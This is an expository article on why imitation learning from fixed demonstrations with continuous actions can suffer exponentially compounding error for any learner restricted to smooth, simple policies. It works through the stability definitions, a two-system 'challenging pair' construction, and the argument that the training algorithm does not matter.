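# Can the form of the policy alone fix imitation error? Lower bounds that hold for every learning algorithm

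## Learning from recorded demonstrations, and how errors grow

Imitation learning builds a controller from examples. A person steers a robot arm by remote control through a task dozens of times, while a computer records the camera images and the person's actions at each moment. A learning algorithm then turns the recordings into a program that can run the arm alone. Engineers like the approach because a demonstration captures things that are hard to write down as a rule, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots. It can also be cheap. In *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023) built a two-armed system for under $20,000 and taught it six delicate tasks, such as slotting in a battery, with about ten minutes of demonstrations.

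The known weakness of learning from demonstrations is that one error can lead to larger ones. Suppose a program has learned to keep a car in its lane from recordings of a good driver. On one bend it steers slightly too weakly, and the car ends up twenty centimetres nearer the verge than the driver ever was. The recordings don't show what to do there, so the program's next action is partly a guess and the car may drift further. The further it drifts, the less useful the recordings are. Some tasks tolerate very little error. When Zhao and colleagues' robot opens a small condiment cup, an error of millimetres is enough to make it fail.

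### States, actions and an unknown system

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, set the problem up as follows. The state x(t) is a list of numbers describing the situation at time step t, for the car perhaps its distance from the lane centre and its heading. The action u(t) is also a list of numbers, such as a steering angle. Both vary continuously. The dynamics f determine what happens next:

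x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

The function f is deterministic. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the expert's policy π\* always gives the same action in the same state, u(t) = π\*(x(t)). The task lasts H steps, and H is called the horizon. Even a short task can have a long horizon. Zhao and colleagues record fifty steps a second, and at that rate a one-minute task has H = 3,000.

The learner receives n trajectories, each listing every state and action of one expert run. The starting states come at random from a fixed distribution. The learner must use these trajectories to produce a policy π̂, the imitator, which then acts by itself in the same system. The learner does not know f, and the recordings reveal it only along the paths the expert took, where each step shows a state, an action and the next state.

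In non-interactive learning, the learner has no further access to the expert or the environment once the demonstrations are recorded. This rules out the best-known remedy for compounding error, DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested on tasks that included steering a car in a racing game. In DAgger, the imitator acts, the expert supplies the correct action for each state the imitator reached, and the imitator is retrained on the dataset with these new examples added. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. However, Zhao and colleagues point out that correcting a robot this way takes time and feels unnatural through a remote-control interface, and letting a half-trained policy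 drive a real car would be unsafe. These drawbacks are a reason to study how well a learner can do with recordings alone.

### Two errors and the gap between them

Simchowitz and colleagues measure an imitator in two ways. Expert-distribution error is how far the imitator's actions are from the expert's on states that the expert visits:

expert-distribution error = Σ (t = 1 to H) √( E ‖π̂(x(t)) − π\*(x(t))‖² ), with x(t) taken from the expert's own runs

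E stands for an average over runs, and the double bars for distance. Execution error is how much worse the imitator does when it acts on its own:

execution error = E[cost of a run under π̂] − E[cost of a run under π\*]

The cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps. Each step's cost lies between 0 and 1 and can change by no more than the state and action do.

Suppose an expert drives for 500 steps exactly on the centre line, and the cost of each step is the car's distance from that line in metres, capped at 1. If the imitator's steering is off by 0.01 radians at every state the expert visits, its expert-distribution error is 500 × 0.01 = 5. If the car corrects itself and never strays more than two centimetres, the execution error is at most 10. If it is instead a metre off by step 100 and stays at least that far away, the execution error is at least 400. Both outcomes are possible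 with an expert-distribution error of 5. *Physical AI* makes the same general point, that low imitation error does not guarantee success when the policy runs.

Both sums grow with H even if nothing compounds, so compounding has to be judged by their ratio. Compounding error is the growth of execution error relative to expert-distribution error as the horizon lengthens. If the ratio grows like H or H², more demonstrations can make up for it. If it grows by 5% a step, it is about 130 after 100 steps and over 17,000 after 200, and no practical amount of data can make up for it. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) call compounding exponential when execution error is at least of the order of C^H times expert-distribution error, for some C above 1. They measure error slightly differently,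 by starting the imitator and the expert from the same state and adding up the squared distances between the two runs, with each step capped at 1. If the total is small, the difference in cost is small too.

### Three ways to use the recordings

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as supervised learning, with states as the inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs. It needs no reward signal and no access to the environment. A policy that outputs one action is usually trained to minimise the squared difference from the expert's action, while one that outputs a probability distribution is usually trained to maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions. Both objectives target expert-distribution error, and neither trains the imitator to recover after it has strayed. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) traces compounding error to this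 lack of correction, so one might suspect that a cleverer training method would do better.

Inverse reinforcement learning treats the demonstrations as evidence of what the expert was trying to achieve. As *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes it, the learner recovers a cost function that explains the expert, then extracts a policy from it by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error against a score. This approach is attractive because a goal carries over to new situations. If the inferred goal is to stay near the centre line, it applies just as well when the car is twenty centimetres away from the line.

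To act on a goal, however, a learner has to know what its actions lead to, and most inverse methods learn that by trying actions in the environment. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* notes that inverse reinforcement learning, unlike cloning, assumes online interaction for its final step. Ho and Ermon's method skips the explicit cost function but still has to interact with the environment. According to the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021), the algorithm repeatedly runs the current policy, trains a classifier to tell these runs from the expert's, and adjusts the policy to make the two harder to tell apart. Methods of this kind fall outside the non-interactive problem, even though they don't interact with the expert. An inverse method stays within that problem if it infers its reward and chooses its policy from the recordings alone, for instance by fitting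 a model of f to the recorded steps and planning in the model.

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a dataset that includes rewards. In the setup described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), an existing policy collects the data once, the data stay fixed during training, and the learned policy acts in the environment only afterward. The existing policy need not be an expert. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that cloning assumes expert data, while offline methods can also learn from mediocre data because the rewards show which stretches went well. It also notes a handicap: the learner cannot test what would have followed from an action that nobody took. In imitation, the dataset consists of the expert's trajectories with the cost of every step attached, so the learner has strictly more information than a cloning algorithm gets.

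### The policy that comes back

The policy class is the set of policies that a learner may return, including how they are executed. It is a separate choice from how the learner processes its data, so any of the three families could return a straight-line rule, a neural network or something more elaborate.

Two mathematical limits describe how tame a policy is. A function g is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes more than L times as fast as its input:

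|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ L ‖z − z′‖

A function is M-smooth if its second derivative exists, is continuous and has absolute value at most M, which means its slope changes at a rate of at most M. The function 0.2x is 0.2-Lipschitz, and its slope never changes. The function sin(10x) is 10-Lipschitz and 100-smooth. The absolute value |x| is 1-Lipschitz but not smooth for any M, because its slope jumps at zero. With a steering rule that has small L and M, a slight change in position changes the steering angle only slightly, and the ratio between the two changes stays steady.

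A Markovian policy chooses its action from the current state only, without using earlier states or the time step. Simchowitz and colleagues call a policy simple if it is Markovian, its average action is a Lipschitz and smooth function of the state, and any randomness around that average has the same distribution in every state. This broad class includes smooth deterministic policies, and therefore experts of that kind. It also includes a neural network that outputs a steering angle plus bell-shaped noise of fixed width.

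Two popular designs in robotics lie outside it. One is action chunking, in which the policy takes an observation every k steps, computes the next k actions, and executes them in order without a new observation. With k = 25 at fifty steps a second, the arm moves for half a second on a single observation, and a task of 3,000 steps becomes 120 decisions. Zhao and colleagues adopted chunking because, they argued, fewer decisions leave fewer occasions for errors to build up. A chunked policy is not Markovian, since the tenth action of a chunk depends on a state that is nine steps old. The robot also need not execute every action the network predicts. Zhao and colleagues' full method predicts a new chunk at every step and averages the overlapping predictions for the current step, so one trained network can yield different policies depending on how the robot uses its output.

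The other design is the diffusion policy, which *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted from image generation. It starts with a sequence of random numbers in place of actions. In each of K rounds, a network uses the latest camera images to estimate the noise in the sequence, and the procedure subtracts part of that estimate and adds a little fresh randomness. The last round produces a usable sequence of actions. Ten rounds take about a tenth of a second on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. The robot then executes some of the predicted actions before the next observation, so diffusion policies usually use chunking.

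Chi and colleagues had in mind tasks that people do in more than one way. In one of them, a robot must push a T-shaped block and can go round it on the left or the right. People do both, and a policy that averages their actions heads straight into the block. A diffusion policy can represent both options and commit to one. Its randomness therefore has a different shape in different states, with two clusters of actions where the routes split and one elsewhere, and the definition of a simple policy excludes this. The rationale does not apply when the expert always does the same thing in the same state, so if a diffusion policy also helps there, it must be for a different reason.

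### When disturbances die out, and when they do not

Whether a small error grows depends on the system as well as on the policy. Control theorists call a system stable when the effects of a disturbance fade, and Simchowitz and colleagues use a very strong form of the idea, exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take any two runs of the same system, one with states x and actions u, the other with states x′ and actions u′. The system is stable in this sense if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every such pair and every t,

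‖x(t+1) − x′(t+1)‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖x(1) − x′(1)‖ + C Σ (k = 1 to t) ρ^(t−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖

The term with the starting states shrinks by the factor ρ at every step, so where a run began soon stops mattering. The sum covers differences in the actions and gives older differences less weight. The word "incremental" refers to comparing two runs with each other rather than one run with a fixed resting point. This suits imitation, where the imitator has to stay close to a moving path.

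The system is open-loop stable if the inequality holds for f itself, with action sequences fixed in advance. It is closed-loop stable with a given policy if the inequality holds when the policy chooses actions based on the state and u is only a perturbation added to those actions.

A system with a single number as its state shows the difference:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t)

Suppose two runs start 0.1 apart and receive the same actions. Subtracting one run from the other cancels the actions, so the gap obeys gap(t+1) = 0.9 × gap(t) and is 0.1 × 0.9^t after t steps. If the actions also differ by 0.01 at every step, this adds at most 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1 to the gap, however long the run. The inequality holds with C = 1 and ρ = 0.9.

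If a policy reacts to the state with u = 0.2x, the state follows x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.2x(t) = 1.1x(t), and the same gap of 0.1 grows by 10% each step.

| Steps after the disturbance | Gap with a fixed action sequence | Gap under the policy u = 0.2x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.0005 | 11.7 |

The policy is smooth, and its actions are never larger than a fifth of the state. The system would have been stable without control, so the policy's feedback causes the instability.

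Suppose also that the expert's policy is u = −0.4x. The state then halves at every step, so the closed loop is stable too. If all the demonstrations stay within 0.001 of zero, the actions of an imitator with u = 0.2x differ from the expert's by at most 0.0006 there, so its expert-distribution error is tiny. From a state of 0.1, however, the expert returns the system to within 0.001 of zero in seven steps, while the imitator drives it further away. The imitator's closed loop is therefore unstable, even though the system is stable both by itself and with the expert.

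A learner that knew f could guard against this by rejecting every policy that fails to stabilise the system. A learner that does not know f cannot do this, because whether a policy is safe depends on f. The system x(t+1) = −0.9x(t) + u(t) is just as stable when left alone. On this system, the policy u = 0.2x is harmless because it multiplies the state by −0.7 at each step, but u = −0.4x multiplies it by −1.3, so the state grows.

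When the imitator stabilises the system, errors compound only mildly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the inequality holds for the system together with an L-Lipschitz imitator, execution error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times expert-distribution error, a factor that does not depend on the task length H. In the scalar system, an imitator with u = −0.1x gives ρ = 0.8, C = 1 and L = 0.1, so the factor is 2.1/0.2 = 10.5. However, it is hard to guarantee that learning from recordings will produce such an imitator.

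### What a lower bound rules out

An upper bound on error can show that a particular method works, but ruling out every method requires a minimax lower bound, which is an amount of error that every learner in a stated class must incur on at least one problem in a stated family. For example, suppose a hidden number is either 0 or 1, and the data are the same in both cases. Whatever guess g a learner makes, the larger of |g − 0| and |g − 1| is at least ½. Averaging, better statistics and unlimited computing time do not help, because the data contain no information about which number is hidden.

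Simchowitz and colleagues describe the general case as a game. A learner commits to an algorithm, and an adversary who knows the algorithm picks an expert and a system from the family. The minimax risk is the expected error when both play as well as possible:

minimax risk = min over learners, max over pairs (π\*, f) in the family, of the expected error

For every learner there is some problem on which it does badly, though different learners may fail on different problems. A lower bound therefore implies that no learner can be guaranteed to do well on the whole family of problems. It does not imply that every system in the family is hard, still less that a typical robot is.

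One of the two ways to restrict the learners in such a game is to restrict the algorithm, for example by requiring it to minimise squared error on the demonstrations. A lower bound under that restriction applies only to behaviour cloning, so another algorithm may still do better. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) raised the question of whether compounding error is inevitable or merely a consequence of behaviour cloning for discrete problems, where the error is known to grow quadratically in H.

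A lower bound that restricts only the policy class covers every non-interactive training method. The learner may clone the demonstrator's behavior, infer rewards, use recorded costs, fit models of the dynamics or use any other method, provided that it does not interact and returns a policy in the class. The bound leaves open only whether a different class might do better. For comparison, Simchowitz and colleagues also define an unrestricted learner, whose policies may depend on the time step and the full history.

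Consider a family of problems in which the demonstrations are fixed, interaction is not allowed, and the system is stable both by itself and with the expert. In these terms, the question in the title is whether there is a policy class, and a learner that returns policies from it, that keeps the execution error on every problem in the family within some factor of the best attainable expert-distribution error, where the factor does not grow exponentially with H. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that no such learner exists for the class of simple policies, however it is trained.

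## A lower bound for smooth policies on stable systems

In Theorem 1, Simchowitz and colleagues compare two errors on one family of problems: the expert-distribution error that a good learner can reach, and the execution error that no learner restricted to simple policies can avoid. Two whole numbers set the difficulty of the family. One part of the expert's policy is an unknown function of k variables, and its first s derivatives have size at most 1, where s is at least 2. From n demonstrations, the best possible accuracy for such a function is of the order of

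ε = n^(−s/k)

For k = 2 and s = 2 this is 1/n, so 1,000 demonstrations give an error of roughly 0.001.

States and actions in this family consist of k + 2 numbers each. Every system is stable both by itself and with its expert, in the strong sense defined above, and the constants C and ρ do not change with n or H. Fixed constants limit how fast the systems and the experts' policies, and their slopes, can change. For every n, and every H of at least 2, two statements hold:

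- Some learner that returns simple policies has an expected expert-distribution error of at most C₁ · ε on every problem in the family.
- For every learner that returns simple policies with L-Lipschitz, M-smooth means, there is a problem in the family on which its expected execution error is at least C₂ · min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²)).

C₁ and C₂ depend only on k and s. The expectation averages over the demonstrations the learner receives and any randomness in the learner and its policy.

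The learner in the first statement returns only policies that are themselves experts for some problem in the family. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that more elaborate policies would not reduce the worst-case error on the expert's states. The additional error arises only when the imitator acts on its own. The systems are not hard to control, since an action of moderate size can take them from any state to any other in one step. The bound holds even if the demonstrations run far beyond the H steps that the imitator has to perform.

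Theorem 2 shows that high cost occurs with at least a fixed probability, so the large average is not due only to a few rare disasters. For every learner of the restricted kind, there is a problem on which every expert run has zero cost but the imitator's cost reaches C₃ · min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²)) with probability at least C₄, where C₃ and C₄ again depend only on k and s. At least a fixed share of the imitator's runs therefore reach this cost, however much data the learner has. That share may be small, because the proof obtains it from a bound of the form c^k with c below 1, which shrinks quickly as k increases.

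Both theorems describe the worst case over a family of problems that Simchowitz and colleagues built for the purpose. In the abstract of the conference version, they write that "there exist stable dynamics" and experts on which any smooth, deterministic imitator fails. Taken literally, this is too strong. On any single problem, a learner that ignores the data and always returns the right expert makes no error, so the lower bound applies only to the family as a whole.

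### Two systems with identical demonstrations

The proof centers on a pair of small linear systems, which Simchowitz and colleagues call the challenging pair. Both systems have a state made up of two numbers, p and q, and an action made up of two numbers, u₁ and u₂.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Next value of p | 1.2p + 0.3q + u₁ | −0.95p + 0.3q + u₁ |
| Next value of q | −0.3p + 0.6q + u₂ | 0.6q + u₂ |
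| Expert's u₁ | −1.2p − 0.3q | 0.95p − 0.3q |
| Expert's u₂ | 0.3p | 0 |

These numbers come from a construction with one parameter, μ, set here to 0.2. The number 1.2 is 1 + μ, 0.3 is 3μ/2, 0.6 is 1 − 2μ and 0.95 is 1 − μ/4. Any μ with 0 < μ ≤ ½ gives a pair with the same properties.

Both systems are stable when left alone. A linear system is stable if all its eigenvalues, the factors by which one step multiplies certain combinations of p and q, are smaller than 1 in size. Disturbances then die out exponentially. System 2 has the eigenvalues −0.95 and 0.6. Both eigenvalues of system 1 are 0.9. In system 1, p by itself would grow by 20% a step, but a positive p pushes q down, and a negative q then pulls p back. If system 1 starts at p = 1 and q = 0, p rises to about 1.59 within seven steps and then fades, falling below 0.1 by step 50.

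Each system is also stable with its own expert. Substituting expert 1's actions into system 1 gives a next p of 1.2p + 0.3q − 1.2p − 0.3q = 0 and a next q of 0.6q. Expert 2 gives the same result on system 2, so in both cases p reaches zero in one step and q shrinks by 40% per step.

Now suppose every demonstration starts with p = 0. Then p stays at zero, q shrinks by the factor 0.6, and the expert's action is u₁ = −0.3q and u₂ = 0. This is the same for both systems, so the demonstrations contain no information about which system produced them.

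The difference matters whenever p is not zero. If the learner returns expert 2 when the true system is system 1, the next p is 1.2p + 0.95p = 2.15p. If it returns expert 1 when the true system is system 2, the next p is −0.95p − 1.2p = −2.15p. Either way, the size of p more than doubles at each step, and an initial deviation of 0.001 exceeds 2 after ten steps. A learner that guesses is right half the time, but its average error still grows exponentially.

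Can a cautious learner find a compromise? Among linear policies, those that match the demonstrations have the form

u₁ = ap − 0.3q, u₂ = bp

where a and b are free, because the recordings never include a nonzero p. The next p is then (1.2 + a)p on system 1 and (a − 0.95)p on system 2. To make p shrink on system 1, a has to lie between −2.2 and −0.2. On system 2 it has to lie between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so no choice of a works for both.

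| Choice of a | Growth of p on system 1 | Growth of p on system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (expert 1) | 0 | −2.15 |
| −0.125 | 1.075 | −1.075 |
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.95 |
| 0.95 (expert 2) | 2.15 | 0 |

The best compromise is a = −0.125, halfway between the two experts. Whatever the value of b, it still lets p grow by 7.5% a step on whichever system is true, or by a factor of about 1,400 after 100 steps. In their proof, Simchowitz and colleagues use a slightly weaker growth factor per step, 1 + μ/4, which is 1.05 for this pair.

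### Why doing nothing is safe but wrong

A policy that always outputs zero stabilises both systems, since both are stable when left alone. But a learner that used this policy, or one close to it, would not match the expert, which acts on the demonstrated states. When p = 0 and q = 1, the expert chooses u₁ = −0.3, which exactly cancels the effect of q on p and keeps p at zero. Under the zero policy on system 1, p instead rises to about 1.16 after nine or ten steps before decaying. This error does not compound, but a learner that keeps the zero policy is still wrong by 0.3q at every demonstrated state, however many demonstrations it has.

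Copying the expert's action, u₁ = −0.3q, is risky because it removes the link with q that restrains p on system 1. If the imitator does nothing else, p grows by 20% a step on that system (row a = 0 in the table above). To prevent this, the imitator has to push against p. But on system 2, p changes sign at each step, so a push against the current p acts in the same direction as the sign change and makes the next swing larger.

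Control theorists have long studied when one controller can stabilise two different systems. The gap metric, which Zames and El-Sakkary introduced in 1981, measures how far apart two systems are in this respect. Here, however, a single controller that stabilises both systems is known to exist, as Simchowitz and colleagues point out. The difficulty is instead that no linear controller stabilises both and also agrees with the experts where the demonstrations are.

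### A source of error that never quite vanishes

The challenging pair alone does not prove the theorem. Its policy is linear, so an imitator can copy u₁ = −0.3q exactly from a single demonstration. If every run starts with p = 0, p then stays at zero and there is nothing to amplify. The slides for Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie's talk *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)* describe linear systems as too "all-or-nothing" for a lower bound. The proof needs an error that shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero.

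Simchowitz and colleagues obtain one by adding a regression problem, that is, the problem of estimating an unknown function from examples. They add k coordinates, written z, to the state, and a second region centred three units from the origin. About half of all runs start there. In a slightly simplified version, the expert's action in this region is u₁ = g(z), where g is the unknown function, and the next value of p is g(z) − u₁. The expert's action therefore cancels g(z), and the state lands exactly on the origin and remains there. An imitator that uses an estimate ĝ lands at

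p = g(z) − ĝ(z)

From then on, the challenging pair determines the motion. If the estimate is off by 0.001 and the imitator uses the best linear compromise, p reaches 1 about 96 steps later.

The remaining runs start close to the origin with p = 0. The proof uses them to ensure that the imitator incurs error if it doesn't copy u₁ = −0.3q. No demonstration from either region contains a state near the origin with nonzero p, and because the expert makes no errors, no demonstration shows it correcting one.

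The accuracy n^(−s/k) follows from a packing argument. In k dimensions, n sample points leave gaps of width about n^(−1/k). A function can have a bump inside such a gap without changing any of the samples. If the function's first s derivatives have size at most 1, a bump of width w can be at most about w^s high, so a bump hidden in the gap can be about n^(−s/k) high. No method can tell from the samples whether the bump is there. The argument doesn't need noise in the samples, so it applies to a deterministic expert.

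The errors also have to be common, because each step's cost cannot exceed 1. Suppose one imitator is off by 0.01 in every run and another is off by 1 in one run out of a hundred, so their average errors are equal. If the system multiplies errors by 100, the first imitator's cost per step can rise to 1 in every run. The second imitator's cost was already at its maximum in the bad runs, so its average stays at 0.01. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore choose functions for which the error is of order ε on a fixed share of inputs.

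Finally, the proof has to join the two regions into a single smooth system that is stable everywhere. It uses bump functions, which equal 1 inside a ball, decrease smoothly outside it, and are zero farther out. They switch the regression problem on in its own region and off elsewhere. A small constant scales down the nonlinear terms so that they cannot undo the stability of the linear part.

### Smooth policies are almost linear near the origin

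So far the imitator has been linear near the origin, but the theorem covers any simple policy, including a neural network with a complicated shape. Taylor's theorem connects the two cases. If a policy's average action is M-smooth, its slope at distance r from the origin differs from its slope at the origin by at most M·r, so close enough to the origin the policy is linear with small corrections.

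The proof uses smoothness twice. First, smoothness lets us infer the policy's approximate slope from its actions. The demonstrations near the origin start from random points in a small ball, in every direction except p. If a policy matches the expert's actions across this ball and its slope cannot change abruptly, its slope must be close to the expert's in each of these directions. Without smoothness, the policy could match the demonstrated actions but have a completely different slope between the sampled points. The slope in the direction of p remains free, as a and b were in the linear case.

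Second, smoothness keeps the error growing near the origin. For p alone, the best compromise has a growth factor of 1.075, and the factor stays above 1.05 as long as the policy's slope changes by less than 0.025. This holds within 0.025/M of the origin, so the error can grow to about 0.025 when M = 1, but only to about 0.00025 when M = 100.

The other coordinates complicate this a little, because an error in p leaks into them and can leak back. Suppose they shrink by the factor 0.6 at each step and receive at most L times the error in p. Their error can then never exceed L/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5L times the error in p. If the imitator's slopes on the demonstrated directions differ from the expert's by at most r, the amount that leaks back is at most 2.5Lr times the error in p. The growth factor of p is therefore at least

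1.075 − 2.5Lr

With L = 1 and r = 0.01, this is 1.05. The calculation is a simplified version of the recursion Simchowitz and colleagues use for the general case. They adapted it from 2017 work by Chi Jin and colleagues on how quickly optimisation methods move away from saddle points, where a tiny displacement in the right direction also grows exponentially.

### Why constant noise does not help

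The proof compares two runs instead of following one, because a simple policy may add noise to its actions, and that noise might sometimes push the state back toward the origin.

For this purpose the family contains one more unknown, a sign that is either +1 or −1. The sign slightly changes where the state lands when the first action is wrong and has no effect when the action is right, so the demonstrations are the same for both signs. But if an imitator gets g(z) wrong, the value of p where it lands differs slightly between the two signs, by an amount proportional to its error.

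Write the imitator's action as m(x) + ζ, where m(x) is the average action in state x and ζ is the noise. Near the origin, with A standing for the linear part of the system, the two runs follow

x(t+1) = A x(t) + m(x(t)) + ζ(t)

x′(t+1) = A x′(t) + m(x′(t)) + ζ(t)

Both lines contain the same ζ(t). This is legitimate because the noise has the same distribution in every state, so each run, viewed separately, still behaves exactly as the policy prescribes. Mathematicians call such a pairing a coupling. Subtracting one line from the other removes the noise:

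x(t+1) − x′(t+1) = A (x(t) − x′(t)) + m(x(t)) − m(x′(t))

Subtracting one run from the other leaves the noise-free system, where the gap between the runs grows by at least 5% a step on system 1 or system 2. The subtraction also removes any constant push in the imitator's average action. If the gap in p reaches size G, then p has size at least G/2 in at least one of the two runs, while under the expert it would be zero.

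So for each starting point and each sequence of noise, the imitator does badly on at least one of four problems, each of which combines one of the two systems with one of the two signs. If the adversary draws one of the four at random, the imitator has at least a one-in-four chance of a large error, provided that its first action was wrong by a typical amount. The average error over the four problems is therefore large, so the error on at least one of them must be large.

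When the noise depends on the state, the two runs need different noise and the cancellation fails. A policy can then randomise in a way that sometimes makes p exactly zero. The proof also does not cover policies that switch their behaviour with time or whose slopes change abruptly near the origin, because it relies on a fixed average action that is almost linear there.

### The price in demonstrations

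As long as 1.05^H · ε is below the cap, each additional step raises the guaranteed error by 5%. Since 1.05^47 is about 10, making a task 47 steps longer cancels a tenfold gain in accuracy. For a robot that acts fifty times a second, 47 steps take less than a second.

The number of demonstrations that a tenfold gain requires depends on the regression problem.

| Variables k | Derivatives s | Accuracy with n demonstrations | Extra data to offset 47 more steps |
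|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | n^(−2) | about 3 times as much |
| 2 | 2 | n^(−1) | 10 times |
| 4 | 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 10 | 2 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times |

Even in the most favourable row, the amount of data must grow exponentially with task length. An extra ten seconds at fifty steps a second adds 500 steps and multiplies the guaranteed error by about 4 × 10¹⁰. If the supervised learning error shrinks like n^(−2), the learner would need about 200,000 times as many demonstrations to compensate. In their slides, Simchowitz and colleagues stress the case k = 1, where the state has only three coordinates and s can be arbitrarily large. Supervised learning is then extremely easy, with errors that shrink like n^(−10) or faster, but the exponential factor remains.

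The exact base matters less than the fact that it exceeds 1. A more detailed version of the theorem uses μ = ¼ and gives a base of 17/16, or 1.0625, which cancels a tenfold gain in about 38 steps. The slides state the bound with 2^H, which is best read as shorthand, because the best compromise on the challenging pair grows by a factor of only 1.19 per step even at μ = ½, the largest value the recipe allows.

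All these figures apply to the hardest problem in the family, not to every robot task.

### The cap, and what it means for neural networks

The guaranteed error never exceeds a constant times 1/(ML²), however long the task. Part of the reason is that a policy with large slopes has a way out that a gentler one lacks. On the challenging pair, consider

u₁ = −0.125p − 0.28q, u₂ = −10p

This policy stabilises both systems, with a largest eigenvalue of magnitude 0.92 on system 1 and 0.95 on system 2. It disagrees with the demonstrations by only 0.02q, whereas the zero policy disagrees by 0.3q. It can copy the expert this closely because it reacts strongly to p. The large term in u₂ makes q respond to p, and the small remaining influence of q on p is then enough to restrain p. This strong reaction gives the policy a Lipschitz constant of about 10. With a larger constant, an even smaller disagreement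 would be enough to stabilise both systems.

The full cap comes from following this trade-off through the proof:

1. For errors to grow, the imitator's slopes must match the expert's to within about 1/L, since the growth factor above was 1.075 − 2.5Lr.
2. A policy's slope can change by about M times the radius of the ball in which the demonstrations start. To pin down the slope to within 1/L, the adversary has to choose a ball with a radius of about 1/(ML).
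3. In a ball this small, a policy whose slopes are off by 1/L produces actions that are off by only 1/L × 1/(ML) = 1/(ML²).

A learner can therefore avoid exponential growth by accepting an error of about 1/(ML²) on the states near the origin. The more detailed theorem also divides the cap by the number of state coordinates. In the short version, the constant C₂ absorbs this factor.

The formal statement fixes the family of problems before it mentions L and M, but in the proof's construction the radius of the ball depends on both. It is therefore safer to think of a separate family for each pair of limits, with starting states that the adversary has tailored to the policy class.

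Dividing the cap by ε gives the largest ratio of execution error to expert-distribution error that the theorem can guarantee. The figures below use C₁ = C₂ = 1 and an accuracy of one in a million.

| L | M | Cap 1/(ML²) | Largest guaranteed ratio | Steps to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | about 283 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.004 | 4,000 | about 170 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.0001 | 100 | about 94 |
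| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0000001 | none | – |

In the last row, the cap is lower than the error on the expert's own states, so the theorem does not guarantee any compounding. Such a policy may still be unsafe, because a policy class with loose limits also contains all the gentle policies, and nothing in ordinary training steers a learner toward the rare steep policy that stabilises both systems. With more data, ε shrinks while the cap stays the same for fixed L and M, so the guaranteed ratio can become arbitrarily large on long tasks.

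L and M are rarely known for a real neural network. Engineers can bound L by multiplying the norms of the network's layers, but the result is often far larger than the network's steepest slope, and overestimating L makes the cap look smaller than it needs to be. M is even harder to bound. Many networks use the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which has the same kink at zero as |x|, so they generally fall outside the theorem.

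Despite that exclusion, the bound may still apply to such a network. The network is made of linear pieces, and if one piece covers the region around the origin, the network behaves there exactly like the linear policies in the challenging pair. The proof also appears to use the limits on slope and curvature only near the states where the expert's runs settle, so steep slopes elsewhere would not help a network escape the bound. To judge whether the bound applies to a particular policy, one would have to measure how sharply its actions change around those states, including in directions that the demonstrations never cover.

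## Why the training method does not matter here

Any learning algorithm takes a dataset, perhaps with some random numbers, and returns a policy. If two problems produce demonstrations with the same distribution, the algorithm returns each policy with the same probability on both. Let F₁ be the set of policies that fail on problem 1 and F₂ the set that fail on problem 2. If every policy in the learner's class belongs to at least one of these sets, then

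P(π̂ ∈ F₁) + P(π̂ ∈ F₂) ≥ 1

and the learner fails on one of the problems at least half the time. The argument depends on the policy class, because every policy in it has to fail somewhere, but it never mentions the algorithm.

Simchowitz and colleagues apply this argument to the four combinations of system and sign described above. For a fixed function g, the demonstrations have the same distribution under all four, so the learner's chances would be the same if the adversary drew the combination after the learner had chosen its policy.

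The learner may know the whole family of problems, the distribution of starting states and the cost function, and may compute for as long as it likes. It lacks only the knowledge of which system it faces. One demonstration from the challenging pair, starting at p = 0 and q = 1, shows why the recordings cannot supply it:

| Step | p | q | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.18 | 0 |
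| 3 | 0 | 0.36 | −0.108 | 0 |

Both systems, each with its own expert, produce exactly these numbers.

### Behaviour cloning, regularisers and optimisers

Suppose a cloning algorithm fits a policy of the form u₁ = ap + cq, with u₂ = 0. Its squared error at a recorded step is (ap + cq + 0.3q)². Since p is zero at every recorded step, c = −0.3 minimizes the error for any value of a. The derivative with respect to a is also zero, so gradient descent leaves a at its starting value. Absolute error and likelihood with noise of fixed width don't depend on a at these steps either.

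A regulariser, an extra term that favours some policies over others, moves a in the same way on both systems. Weight decay, for example, penalises large coefficients and pulls a toward zero, which is safe on system 2 but lets p grow by 20% a step on system 1. A penalty that pulled a toward −1.2 would suit system 1 perfectly but make p more than double at each step on system 2.

Very strong weight decay also shrinks c and ends at the zero policy, which is stable on both systems. But with a = 0, system 1 becomes stable only when |c| is below 1/30, and by then the imitator has lost eight-ninths of the expert's action.

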